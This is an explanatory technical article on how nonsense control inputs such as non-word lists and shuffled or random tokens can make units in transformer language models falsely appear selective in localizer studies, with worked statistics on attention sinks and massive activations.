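# Nonsense Control Inputs and False Selectivity in Neural Networks

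## How control inputs are used to find selective units

A localizer is a procedure for finding the parts of a neural network that serve a particular capability, such as understanding sentences, doing arithmetic or working out what another person believes. A researcher runs the network on intact inputs, which require the capability, and on control inputs, which should not require it but should otherwise match the intact inputs. The parts that respond more strongly to the intact inputs are candidates for serving the capability.

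Researchers often use nonsense as the control: lists of non-words (pronounceable letter strings such as "blay" that are not words of the language), scrambled text, random symbols, or input with added noise. Nonsense removes the relevant content thoroughly, but it is also off-distribution (rare or absent in the network's training data). The network may therefore process it differently in ways unrelated to the capability, and some parts of the network may look selective for the intact input only because the control is off-distribution.

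### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns large language models, which predict the next piece of a text. Nearly all of them are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that share the same design, each processing the output of the one before.

A tokenizer splits the input text into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary that the model's builders derive from a large sample of text. Frequent words usually get their own token, and rare strings are split into several. Each token enters the network as a vector, or list of numbers.

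At each token position, every block of the network adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. A unit is one coordinate of an activation vector, such as dimension 1,000 of the residual stream after block 12. The same dimension after block 13 counts as a separate unit, although the two values are closely related because block 13 only adds to the existing value.

Attention is the step in a block that moves information between positions. For each position, the block computes weights over positions in the text, then adds in a weighted average of vectors computed from those positions. In most current language models, the weights cover only the position itself and earlier ones, so only the last token has access to the whole input. The weights sum to one, so some position must receive weight even when nothing earlier in the text is useful.

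A normalisation layer rescales the residual stream before each block receives it. The common variant RMSNorm divides each coordinate $h_j$ by the root mean square of all $d$ coordinates, $\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_k h_k^2}$, and multiplies the result by a learned constant. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first. In both variants, the value a block receives for one coordinate depends on all the others.

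### From two stimulus sets to a list of units

The procedure starts with two sets of stimuli. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) used 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words. The researcher runs the network on every stimulus separately and records the activations, typically at the output of each block.

A stimulus has many tokens, so each unit produces many values per stimulus, which must be reduced to one for the localizer. This is commonly done by taking the value at the final token or averaging over all tokens. AlKhamissi and colleagues used the final token to look for language units, and the average to look for units involved in reasoning and social inference. Either method produces a table with one number for each unit and stimulus.

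Then comes a test statistic for each unit, usually Welch's t. Let $\bar{x}_I$ and $\bar{x}_N$ be the unit's mean activation over the $n_I$ intact and the $n_N$ control stimuli, and $s_I^2$ and $s_N^2$ the sample variances. Then

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_I - \bar{x}_N}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_I^2}{n_I} + \dfrac{s_N^2}{n_N}}}$$

Unlike Student's t, this version does not assume that the unit varies equally in both conditions, which makes it a sensible choice when one condition is nonsense. The t value measures how reliable a difference is given the noise, and only indirectly how large it is. With 240 stimuli per condition and equal variances, t is about 11 times the mean difference divided by the standard deviation. A unit whose mean shifts by 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.01 therefore has a t of about 11, while one whose mean shifts by 5 with a standard deviation of 20 has a t of only about 2.7.

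Finally, the researcher ranks all units by t and keeps the top k. LLaMA-3-8B, with 32 blocks and 4,096 dimensions, has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 units at the block outputs, so a cut at the top 1% keeps 1,310 of them. It would keep the same number even if no unit in the network were selective for anything.

Some studies apply the test to absolute activations. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026) compared grammatical with ungrammatical sentences, taking the absolute value of activations at the last token before computing t. If a unit averages −3 on intact inputs and −1 on controls, with little noise, its t is negative on signed values, which puts it at the bottom of the ranking, but positive on absolute values, which may put it at the top. Absolute values therefore pick out units that the intact input pushes further from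 zero in either direction. They also make the localizer more sensitive to anything that stretches or shrinks the whole activation vector, because stretching the vector raises every absolute value but raises some signed values and lowers others.

### A contrast borrowed from brain imaging

The contrast between sentences and non-words comes from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Language areas sit in somewhat different places in different people, so averaging brains by location blurs them. Fedorenko, Hsieh and colleagues (2010), in *New Method for fMRI Investigations of Language*, therefore proposed finding the areas separately in each person with a short standard test. Earlier imaging studies had used similar contrasts, but this paper added a validated localizer that other experiments could build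 on. Participants read sentences such as "THE DOG CHASED THE CAT ALL DAY LONG" and lists of mostly non-words such as "BOKER DESH HE THE DRILES LER CICE FRISTY'S". The sentences require a reader to look up word meanings and combine them, while the lists require hardly any of that.

Non-words are a good control for people because so much else stays the same. Fedorenko and colleagues showed words and non-words one at a time in the centre of a screen, in capitals and at the same pace, and matched the lists on low-level properties. In a later version of the test, described in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, software generated non-words whose sound patterns matched those of the real words. Visual processing and the first stages of reading are therefore about the same in both conditions, so subtracting one response from the other should remove their contribution.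 *Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* describes responses to visual perception and reading as being "subtracted out".

Even for people, the control condition is an imperfect match for sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues worried that sentences might produce a stronger response simply because they are more interesting than gibberish and keep participants more alert. In a second experiment, they asked participants after each string whether a given item had appeared in it. Non-words are harder to remember (accuracy was 85.5%, against 98.4% for sentences), so any effect of attention should now have strengthened the response to non-words instead. The activation maps still looked similar to those from the first experiment. A smaller problem is that the contrast also picks up some areas sensitive to sound structure below the level of the word,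 according to *The Extended Language Network*.

Matching words and non-words for human readers may not match them for a language model. The model receives only tokens, so a shared typeface or pace of presentation makes no difference to it. A common word will often be one token, while a non-word such as "MALVITE" will probably be split into several, in an order that the training data seldom or never contained. Twelve words and twelve non-words are the same length for a person reading one item at a time, but they may well differ in their number of tokens and in how often each token and each sequence of tokens occurred in training. They also differ in surprisal, the negative log probability that a language model gives a token in its context.

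Oddity itself may also affect a system that processes language. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used a language model to pick sentences that should excite or quiet the brain's language areas, then scanned new participants. Mildly odd sentences such as "Turin loves me not, nor will." drew strong responses, and plain ones such as "We were sitting on the couch." drew weak ones. Surprisal and well-formedness were among the main determinants of response strength. Lists of non-words are odder still but draw only weak responses from the same areas, so the relation between oddity and response is apparently not simple even in the brain, and it would be rash to guess its direction in a network.

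### The inference and the premise that fails

Psychologists call the reasoning behind a localizer cognitive subtraction. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, state it for the brain before they adapt the method to language models: activity common to both conditions cancels, and what remains belongs to the task of interest. Written as premises about a unit in a network, it runs:

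1. The intact and control conditions differ only in whether they call on the capability.
2. The unit responds reliably more to the intact condition.
3. So the unit serves the capability.

Even if both premises are true, 3 does not strictly follow. A unit might respond when the capability is in use without contributing to it. *Three Research Strategies of Neuroscience and the Future of Legal Imaging Evidence* argues similarly that subtraction shows a brain region is active during a mental process, but not that activity in the region implies the process. Ablation tests whether chosen units contribute by setting them to zero or another fixed value and measuring what the network can no longer do. The problem with nonsense controls, however, is in premise 1.

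Let $\mu_i(I)$ be the mean response of unit $i$ to the intact inputs and $\mu_i(N)$ its mean response to the nonsense control. Now imagine a third set of inputs, $M$, that lacks the capability-relevant content but is just as ordinary as the intact set. Adding and subtracting $\mu_i(M)$ gives

$$\mu_i(I) - \mu_i(N) = \underbrace{\left[\mu_i(I) - \mu_i(M)\right]}_{C_i} + \underbrace{\left[\mu_i(M) - \mu_i(N)\right]}_{U_i}$$

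Here $C_i$ is the capability part of the measured difference and $U_i$ is the unnaturalness part. The localizer measures only their sum. False selectivity occurs when the sum is reliably positive even though $C_i$ is zero or negative, so the whole difference comes from $U_i$. Milder cases also distort the ranking. A unit with $C_i = 0.1$ and $U_i = 0.9$ will rank above one with $C_i = 0.6$ and $U_i = 0$ if the two are about equally noisy. A negative $U_i$ can also keep a unit that serves the capability from being selected.

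In all these cases, premise 2 may be true and the statistics sound, but premise 1 fails because the conditions also differ in how ordinary they are. Adding more stimuli of the same kind does not help, because it shrinks the noise in the denominator of t but leaves $U_i$ unchanged, so the falsely selective unit scores even higher. A similar problem arises in brain imaging, where *An information theory account of cognitive control* observes that researchers almost never quantify how much information each condition carries, and that a difference in activation may come from that, or from the probability of the events, instead of from the property under study.

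The equation is an identity and assumes nothing about the network, but it can only be applied if the set $M$ exists. Such a set is easy to imagine for a narrow capability. For example, a story about an outdated photograph is as ordinary as a story about a mistaken belief. It is hard to imagine for language as a whole, because ordinary text for a language model requires language more or less by definition, so one would first have to specify which part of language is being studied.

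The split also depends on which intermediate inputs are used. If the capability is handling grammar, for example, one could instead use sentences with normal grammar and made-up content words, which are strange but still require the capability. Both choices give the same $C_i$ only if the capability adds the same amount to the response in strange text as in ordinary text. This condition resembles the assumption of "pure insertion", that mental processes are separable and, to a first approximation, do not influence one another. *A Non-cognitive Behavioral Model for Interpreting Functional Neuroimaging Studies* explains that cognitive subtraction originally rested on this assumption. In a network whose normalisation layers make every coordinate depend on all the others, there is little reason to expect the two amounts to be exactly equal.

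How large $U_i$ is in real networks is a matter for measurement; the algebra only shows where it would hide.

### Chance findings and narrow stimulus sets

A list of selective units can be wrong for other reasons, which need different remedies. One reason is the large number of tests. If none of the 131,072 units in the example above were selective, about 6,550 would still pass a one-sided test at the 5% level, five times as many as the top-1% cut keeps. Correcting for multiple testing addresses this, as does repeating the localizer on new stimuli, because chance findings are unlikely to recur.

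Kryvosheieva and colleagues did the latter for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models. Localizing on two separate halves of the sentence pairs gave lists that shared between 63% and 95% of their units, depending on the phenomenon. When they instead used only grammatical sentences and randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", the overlap fell to 1.03%, close to the 1% expected by chance. This is good evidence that the method doesn't select units by chance, or simply because their activations are unusually large or variable. But it doesn't rule out selection for unnaturalness, because both halves of the relabelled data are equally ordinary and $U_i$ is therefore absent by construction. In a comparison with nonsense, $U_i$ would recur in every fresh sample as reliably as $C_i$.

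The other error comes from stimulus sets too narrow to show most of what a unit responds to. The localizer for social inference in Jamaa and colleagues contrasts ten stories about false beliefs with ten about outdated photographs, and their localizer for mathematical reasoning contrasts hard with easy additions and subtractions. A unit that prefers the belief stories may be responding to verbs of thinking, or to people, and may respond as strongly to many other things that the twenty stories do not contain. In tests on 11 language models and 5 vision-language models, zeroing the top 1% of units did not lower scores on the matching benchmarks significantly more than zeroing random units did. Zeroing units from the mathematical localizer lowered scores on the social benchmarks more than zeroing units from the social localizer did.

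Nonsense inputs cannot explain that result, because both conditions used ordinary stories or ordinary sums. Jamaa and colleagues recommend broader stimulus sets, and *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies*, a primer on another brain-imaging method, advises using several different controls to give more confidence in a claim of specificity. This advice is also sound for networks, provided that the extra controls are not all nonsense. A unit may respond more strongly to its preferred inputs than to non-words, scrambled words and random characters, but all three comparisons share the same flaw.

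## What nonsense inputs change inside a transformer

Nonsense can differ from ordinary text at every stage from the tokenizer to the last block of the network. Hardly any of the measurements below were made to check a localizer. Most come from research on attention, activation geometry or multilingual models, which used shuffled words or random tokens for other purposes. They are good evidence of what can change, but weaker evidence of how much changes with the non-word lists that localizers typically use.

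### The tokens

The first difference arises before the network has computed anything, because the tokenizer usually splits non-words into several fragments. If every word of a twelve-word sentence is one token and every non-word in the control is three, the sentence has 12 tokens and the control 36. Those figures are only an illustration, but there is evidence for the direction. Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, gave dozens of models up to 2,048 tokens of each text, and found that this limit covered fewer characters once they had scrambled the text. (Adding random noise to the embeddings avoids the problem, because the tokens stay the same and only their vectors change.)

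The control's extra length matters even if the fragments have no other effect. At the last position, a model that spread its attention evenly would give each token a weight of 1/12 in the sentence and 1/36 in the control. In a localizer that averages activations over all tokens, the first token gets about 8% of the weight in the sentence's average but under 3% in the control's. This difference could have a large effect because, in many models, a few activations at the first token are far larger than those at other tokens.

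A localizer that uses only the final token's activations has a different problem. The sentence ends on a whole word or a full stop, while the control ends on the tail of a non-word, perhaps the "ITE" of "MALVITE". The model uses the activations at that position to predict the next token, which is likely to start a new sentence after a full stop but may add more letters after a fragment. A unit that distinguishes the ends of sentences from the middles of words would look selective for language. This is an inference from how the models work, and the size of the effect on real localizer stimuli is an open question.

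There is more direct evidence that the written form of a text affects which units respond, even when the meaning stays the same. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, transliterated sentences in languages such as Hindi, Russian and Chinese into the Latin alphabet. They then looked for language-associated units in the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. They computed how often each unit's activation was positive in each language and kept the units whose activity was most concentrated in a few languages.

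The lists for the original and transliterated text overlapped little, with a Jaccard similarity (the number of units on both lists divided by the number on either) typically below 0.3. In Llama-3.2-1B, the average overlap rose slightly towards the middle layers but never above about 0.3, so the separation isn't confined to the layers nearest the input. It also persisted in models with 8 and 9 billion parameters, which could translate the transliterated text reasonably well, so failure to understand the text is an unlikely explanation. Because transliteration makes a text rarer as well as splitting it differently, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of fragmentation.

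### Attention to the first token

Each block runs several attention computations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own attention weights. In most language models, a large share of this weight goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested whether nonsense disturbs this pattern. They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 0.3 of the attention weight on average, and computed the percentage of such heads in each model. The inputs were ordinary text, tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary, and a single random token repeated throughout.

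| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00% | 70.29% | 62.28% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49% | 75.21% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47% | 90.13% | 0.00% |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02% | 91.23% | 0.00% |

The sink persists in all four models when the input is random tokens, but attention still changes. In Mistral-7B, the share of heads that meet the criterion falls by 22 percentage points, which is about 228 of its 1,024 heads. In LLaMA2-7B, which has the same number of heads, only about 24 stop meeting it.

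The threshold makes these counts rough. A head whose average weight on the first token falls from 0.9 to 0.4 counts as unchanged, but one that falls from 0.31 to 0.29 counts as lost. Gu and colleagues also compared 17 kinds of ordinary text and found that the kind of text had a negligible effect on the percentage. Mistral's drop is therefore probably larger than any that a change of subject matter would cause, but this is less clear for LLaMA2's drop.

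Many tokenizers put a special marker at the start of every text, and whether it is present can matter more than the choice of control. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) measured the share of heads with a sink on the first token of Wikipedia text, with and without the marker. In Mistral-7B-v0.3 the share was 98% with the marker and 3% without it. In Llama-2-7B it was 93% either way. A researcher who added the marker to the sentences but not to the control would therefore find a large difference in Mistral that had nothing to do with the words.

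### Why one repeated token removes the sink

The zeros in the last column of the table have a simple mathematical explanation. For every position $j$, a head computes a value vector $v_j$ from the residual stream. Its output at position $i$ is a weighted average of the values up to that point:

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

Suppose the input is one token repeated, and the model adds no information about position to the token vectors. Then every position enters the first block with the same vector and has the same value $v$, so

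$$o_i = v \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} = v$$

whatever the weights are. The first position can attend only to itself, so its output is $v$ as well. The normalisation and feed-forward steps apply the same function to every position separately, which means that identical inputs give identical outputs. All positions therefore leave the first block with the same vector, and the argument repeats for the second block and every later one.

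The first position receives nothing from later positions, so its activations must be the same as in any other text that begins with the same token. In the LLaMA models, the first token of a text has massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream. When the input is one token repeated, every position has the same activations as the first, and so has these large values too.

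When all positions are equally sink-like, none attracts extra weight. If attention were perfectly even, position $i$ would give the first token a weight of $1/i$. Over 64 tokens, this weight averages $(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac{1}{64})/64 \approx 0.07$, far below the threshold of 0.3. Over 16 tokens, it averages about 0.21, which probably explains why Kiya and colleagues, using a threshold of 0.2, found apparently strong sinks in uniform sequences of 16 tokens but not in longer ones.

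The derivation depends on how a model encodes position. Most current models rotate the query and key vectors, whose match determines the attention weight, and some lower the weights of distant tokens. Both methods change $\alpha_{ij}$ but not the value vectors, so the result holds. GPT-2 instead adds a learned vector for each position to the token vectors. Identical tokens therefore enter the first block with different vectors, and GPT2-XL keeps most of its sink.

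Fu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Needs to Focus*, found a second exception in GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model adds a learned term to the denominator of the attention weights, so the weights on real tokens sum to less than one, and $\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v$ no longer equals $v$. The sum of the weights can also differ between positions.

Kiya and colleagues tested the idea that a token becomes a sink because its output contains only its own value. In ordinary text without the start marker, they forced the sixteenth token to attend only to itself. The share of heads with a sink at that position rose from under 1% to between 47% and 84% in four models, though only from 4% to 15% in Mistral. Doing this in only the first three layers produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model, so the state that makes a token a sink seems to form early and then be used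 by later layers.

Putting one different token at the front of an otherwise uniform sequence raised the share of heads with an attention sink on the first token from zero to 78% in Llama-2-7B, 77% in Llama-3.2-3B and 55% in Qwen2-7B, but to only 15% in Mistral and 0.6% in Pythia-1B. Positions in a uniform sequence are equal as a matter of mathematics, but the effect of making the sequence slightly less uniform evidently varies between models.

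Few localizers use one repeated token as a control, though some use strings of identical placeholders or a masked sentence in which the same symbol replaces every word. A start marker would make the sequence non-uniform, so the exact result wouldn't apply. A short run of identical tokens at the start of a text, with no marker before it, would still have several sink-like positions. In the Llama models, Kiya and colleagues found large activations at all the identical tokens before the first different one, and ordinary activations afterwards.

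### Norms and variances

Fu and colleagues illustrate the effect on vector lengths by comparing the first 15 tokens of a fairy tale, "Once upon a time, in a land far, far away, there lived", with the word "sink" repeated 15 times. The table gives the norms of the query, key and value vectors in Qwen3-4B and in BLOOM, an older multilingual model that encodes position by lowering the attention weights of distant tokens.

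| Vector | First token of the fairy tale | Its later tokens | Repeated token, all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, query | 1.46 | 6.07 to 8.20 | 1.46 |
| Qwen3-4B, key | 3.07 | 4.37 to 5.78 | 3.05 to 3.07 |
| Qwen3-4B, value | 0.46 | 2.61 to 4.75 | 0.46 |
| BLOOM, query | 6.12 | 7.48 to 9.26 | 6.10 |
| BLOOM, key | 13.00 | 13.55 to 15.74 | 12.98 |
| BLOOM, value | 0.15 | 4.97 to 8.75 | 0.13 |

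Under repetition the norms are flat and close to those of the first token in ordinary text, even though the two tokens are different words. The derivation predicts this if the first position ends up in much the same state whatever token occupies it. The variances show the same pattern. In Qwen3-4B, the variance of the value vector's coordinates is 0.0017 for the first token of the fairy tale and between 0.053 and 0.176 for the later ones. Under repetition it is 0.0017 at every position.

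In Qwen3-4B, the value vector at the last position, where many localizers take measurements, is about ten times as long for the fairy tale as for the repeated token. In BLOOM, it is about 46 times as long. Almost any measure that depends on magnitude would separate the two inputs, even if the units measured have nothing to do with stories or grammar. These figures come from one text per condition, so they show how large the difference can be but not how much it varies.

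Findings conflict on whether the residual stream is larger at the first token than at other tokens. Gu and colleagues found that its norm is much larger at the first token from the second block of LLaMA3-8B onwards, although that token's keys and values are smaller. The main text of *Attention Needs to Focus* likewise describes the variance of the first token's hidden state (its vector between blocks) as much greater than that of other tokens. But the paper's appendix reports the opposite for Qwen3-4B, with a norm of 7.2 for the first token and 14.2 to 17.7 for the rest.

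One possible explanation is that the appendix values were recorded after a normalisation layer. The layer divides every coordinate by a quantity that the few massive ones dominate, and its learned constants may then shrink those few as well. The values may instead come from late in the network, where massive activations tend to weaken. In either case, a researcher could find the same token's state unusually large or unusually small depending on where they record it.

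All of this concerns repetition, the extreme case. Non-words contain many different tokens, so the averaging argument doesn't apply to them, and there is no reason to expect their norms to flatten similarly. Their norms may change differently, but one would have to measure that.

### The spread of activations

Nonsense inputs can also change how activation vectors are arranged relative to one another. One measure of this is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of points varies locally. Activation vectors in a 4,096-dimensional space, for example, may lie close to a curved surface with only ten or twenty dimensions.

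A common way to estimate intrinsic dimension starts by dividing each point's distance to its second nearest neighbour by its distance to its nearest. If the points have intrinsic dimension $d$ and are spread evenly at that scale, the probability that this ratio exceeds $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. The median ratio is then $2^{1/d}$, which is about 1.07 for ten dimensions and 1.035 for twenty, so a median closer to 1 indicates a higher dimension.

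In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) applied a related estimator, based on the second and fourth neighbours, to the tokens within a text. They ran 2,244 passages of 1,024 tokens through four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, both intact and with their tokens shuffled. In every case the dimension peaked in the early to middle layers, and shuffling raised the peak.

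For one passage in Llama 3 8B, they also varied the amount of shuffling, from rearranging blocks of 256 tokens to rearranging single tokens. The more they shuffled the passage, the higher its intrinsic dimension peaked. Intrinsic dimension was also strongly correlated with a passage's average surprisal. This fits the idea that tokens in less predictable text spread over more directions, though it doesn't show that surprisal causes the change.

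The result reverses for last tokens. Viswanathan and colleagues note that an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues (2025) took the last token of each of many prompts, estimated the dimension of the resulting set of points, and found it lower for shuffled prompts than for intact ones. Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024) expected this result on theoretical grounds in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*. They generated sets of 10,000 sentences from an artificial grammar and shuffled the words within each sentence. Shuffling keeps the words but destroys their combined meaning, so the last token should carry less information that distinguishes one sentence from another. They report that, by the end of training, intrinsic dimension reflects meaningful combination, while the number of linear dimensions reflects the superficial variety of word forms.

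The two findings are compatible because one concerns the tokens within a passage and the other concerns the final tokens of many passages. Tokens within a coherent passage share a subject, which plausibly keeps their activations closer to a low-dimensional surface, and shuffling removes that constraint. Across passages, shuffling removes some of the meaning that set the final tokens apart. Both effects matter because some localizers read the final token and others average over all tokens. A control that makes activations more varied within each stimulus could make them less varied between stimuli, which would affect the variance in the denominator of t.

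### How kinds of nonsense compare

Ranking controls by how far they are from ordinary text seems natural, with shuffled words closest and random tokens farthest. Maiorca and colleagues provide some support for this ranking. They scored every token in a text by how much attention it received, averaged over heads and over the positions that could attend to it. They then removed the effect of position and correlated different models' scores for the same text.

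Among models with the Pythia tokenizer, the correlation was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on text with shuffled words, between 0.60 and 0.72 on text with shuffled characters, and 0.60 on random tokens. In a larger comparison of 67 models, each model's agreement with the average of the others was 0.87 on natural documents but only 0.61 on artificial ones. The artificial documents consisted of one sentence repeated, random strings of the four DNA letters, or rows of random symbols.

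The limit of 2,048 tokens covered less of the scrambled texts, so the conditions didn't match. Maiorca and colleagues therefore treat the size of the gaps below shuffled words in the ranking as provisional, but they consider the difference between real text and shuffled words reliable.

A bigger difficulty is that the correlation measures agreement between models, not how stable each model's attention is. If every model shifted its attention in the same way on random tokens, the correlation would stay high even if the shift were large. It would be low if the models already differed on some kind of input, even though none of them had done anything unusual. The falling correlation does suggest that responses to nonsense differ more from model to model.

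Maiorca and colleagues prove that, under certain smoothness assumptions, two models with sufficiently similar predictions also depend on their input tokens in similar ways. They also show that attention roughly tracks this dependence. Training pushes models towards similar predictions on real text, but does much less to make them agree about random tokens. An artefact that appears with a nonsense control in one model may therefore be weaker, or affect different units, in another.

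Shuffling words appeared to have a much milder effect in experiments by Verma and colleagues, who permuted the words within sentences and repeated their search for language-associated units. The search found many of the same units, with a Jaccard similarity often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts such as Thai and Japanese. The distributions of how often each unit was active and how evenly its activity was spread over languages were also nearly identical before and after shuffling. Transliteration changed the units far more, even though it leaves word order and meaning intact.

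The units that still appeared after shuffling affected the model's predictions. Setting them to zero in Llama-3.2-1B raised perplexity (the exponential of average surprisal) by 12% in English and 179% in Hindi, while zeroing the same number of random units changed it by about 5%. Zeroing the units that appeared only with the original word order had little effect.

This result does not establish that scrambled sentences are a sound control. Verma and colleagues selected units that tell languages apart, and shuffled Hindi is still obviously Hindi. They also counted each activation as on or off, so a unit whose average fell from 3 to 1 could look stable, although a localizer based on t would detect the fall. Shuffled Hindi also contains almost exactly the same tokens as the original sentences, unlike a list of non-words.

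The apparent effect of a nonsense input depends as much on what is measured as on how the input is altered. In Llama 3 8B, Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling tokens across long passages raised the intrinsic dimension of the token vectors, while Verma and colleagues found that most of the same units remained language-associated when words were shuffled within sentences. The two treatments weren't quite the same. Still, a control can activate nearly the same units while changing how the vectors spread out. Neither result gives the change in a particular unit's mean.

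The contrast between shuffling and transliteration tentatively suggests that changing the tokens disturbs a network more than changing their order, which would make non-words a more disruptive control than scrambled sentences. But the ranking could differ in another network, and the same control can affect two networks very differently. Random tokens removed the sink from about ten times as many heads in Mistral-7B as in LLaMA2-7B. Researchers therefore have to measure the size of the shift in the network they are studying, using their actual control and the same layers and token positions as the localizer.

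## How a network-wide shift becomes a list of selective units

When a nonsense control changes activations throughout a network, a localizer can list individual units as selective even if the change is unrelated to the capability. Some simple calculations show how this would happen for a shift of a given size, but because they use invented numbers, they don't show that real controls cause such a shift.

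### Rescaling every activation

The simplest case is a control that changes only the scale of the activations. Suppose a unit has mean $m$ and standard deviation $d$ over the intact stimuli, and the control multiplies all its values by $s$. The control mean is then $sm$ and the control standard deviation is $sd$. With $n$ stimuli per condition, Welch's t comes to about

$$t = \frac{m - sm}{\sqrt{\dfrac{d^2}{n} + \dfrac{s^2 d^2}{n}}} = \frac{m(1-s)\sqrt{n}}{d\sqrt{1+s^2}}$$

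If a control shrinks every activation by 15% ($s = 0.85$) and each condition has 240 stimuli, the number that AlKhamissi and colleagues used, a unit whose mean is five times its standard deviation gets $t \approx 5 \times 0.15 \times 15.49 / 1.31 \approx 8.9$. With 131,072 units, even the strict Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, requires a t of only about 5.0. The unit therefore passes, although it carries no information about the capability. It would also rank above a unit that does respond to the capability, with a mean half a standard deviation higher for intact inputs and no change of scale. That unit's t would be about 5.5.

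Since $s$ and $n$ are the same for every unit, the units rank by $m/d$ alone. The table gives $t$ for several values of $m/d$ and three sizes of shrinkage, with 240 stimuli per condition.

| $m/d$ | Control 3% smaller | Control 5% smaller | Control 15% smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 35.4 |

The top-ranked units are those whose mean is large relative to their variation. A very small change of scale is enough to give the steadiest of them a high t. A real control is unlikely to multiply every unit by exactly the same number, but an uneven shift would still favor steady units, because the same percentage change gives them a higher t.

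The sign of the mean also matters. If a unit's mean is $-5d$, the same shrinkage gives a t of $-8.9$ on signed values but $8.9$ on absolute values.

When the control has the larger norm, the signs reverse. If the control multiplies every activation by 1.18, which is 1/0.85, the unit with mean $5d$ has a t of $-8.9$ and the unit with mean $-5d$ has a t of 8.9. A localizer that uses signed values would therefore still list steady units, but those with negative means.

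With absolute values, the larger norm instead hides selective units. Suppose a unit's mean for intact inputs is $5.5d$, where $d$ is the standard deviation, and $0.5d$ of that is a real response to the capability. The control raises the remaining $5d$ to about $5.9d$, so t is about $-3.8$ and the unit appears selective for nonsense. The rescaling lowers t least for noisy units with small means, so they would rank higher.

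### Outlier dimensions and massive activations

The steady units at the top of the ranking may include outlier dimensions, whose typical magnitude is far larger than that of other units in the same layer. Researchers first studied these in BERT, a 2018 language model. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reviews this early work, which found outliers in a few fixed dimensions and attributed them mainly to LayerNorm's learned weights and biases. In 2021, Kovaleva and colleagues reported that clipping such outliers severely damaged a model's performance. In 2022, Dettmers and colleagues described outliers in GPT models that appeared in the same dimensions whatever the input. These were a practical problem because extreme values are hard to store at low numerical precision.

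Mingjie Sun and colleagues used the name "massive activations" in 2024 for extreme values at only a few tokens. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) gives their definition as a magnitude above 100 and at least 1,000 times the median. An outlier dimension is large at most tokens, so it affects a localizer's measurement at any position, whereas a massive activation affects it only if the localizer uses the token that carries it or includes that token in an average.

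Massive activations and outlier dimensions can occur together or separately. Qiu and colleagues found that dimensions 1423 and 1806 of Qwen3-235B exceeded 1,000 at the first token, and that dimension 1423 was also unusually large at most other tokens. In Qwen3-Next, the largest activation was only 38.5, but dimension 1572 was consistently larger than the rest. GPT-OSS had outlier dimensions without massive activations.

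Large magnitude doesn't by itself raise $m/d$, because a unit a thousand times larger than its neighbours may also vary a thousand times more. These units are suspect because their activations are steady. *Rethinking the Outlier Distribution* describes massive activations as fixed in size within particular dimensions regardless of the input tokens, and *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) as largely unchanging across inputs.

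But if their size is the same for every input, including nonsense, t should be near zero. They would reach the top of the list only if nonsense shifted them slightly but consistently. For a unit with $m/d = 100$, a 1% shift would give a t of 11. Whether real controls cause such shifts would have to be measured.

When a sentence and its control differ in token count, averaging over tokens can produce a large shift even if the massive activation itself doesn't change. For example, a coordinate might have a value of about 1,000 at the first token and near zero elsewhere. Its average is about 83 over a sentence of 12 tokens and 28 over a control of 36 tokens, so $s$ is about one third. If $m/d$ is 5, $t$ is about 49.

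Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations through Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two early feed-forward steps add extreme values to the residual stream. These values persist through the middle of the network until a few late steps cancel them by adding values of the opposite sign.

Sun and colleagues tested the vocabulary of seven models and found that over 98% of tokens produced massive activations when placed first in the text. The exceptions were mainly rare characters from scripts with little training data. A control made of unusual symbols could therefore start with a token that doesn't produce a massive activation, unlike the first token of almost any ordinary sentence.

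The measured size of the extremes varies greatly. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports a maximum of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and only 30 to 40 in the final layers of Llama-3-8B. But Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama-3-8B for nearly every token they placed first. The lower figure may come from measurements that left out the first token.

Training choices also affect how large activations become. When Sun and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, its largest activation was 12,275 instead of 3,818, and its predictions were slightly worse. An activation's size is therefore a poor guide to how much it contributes to performance.

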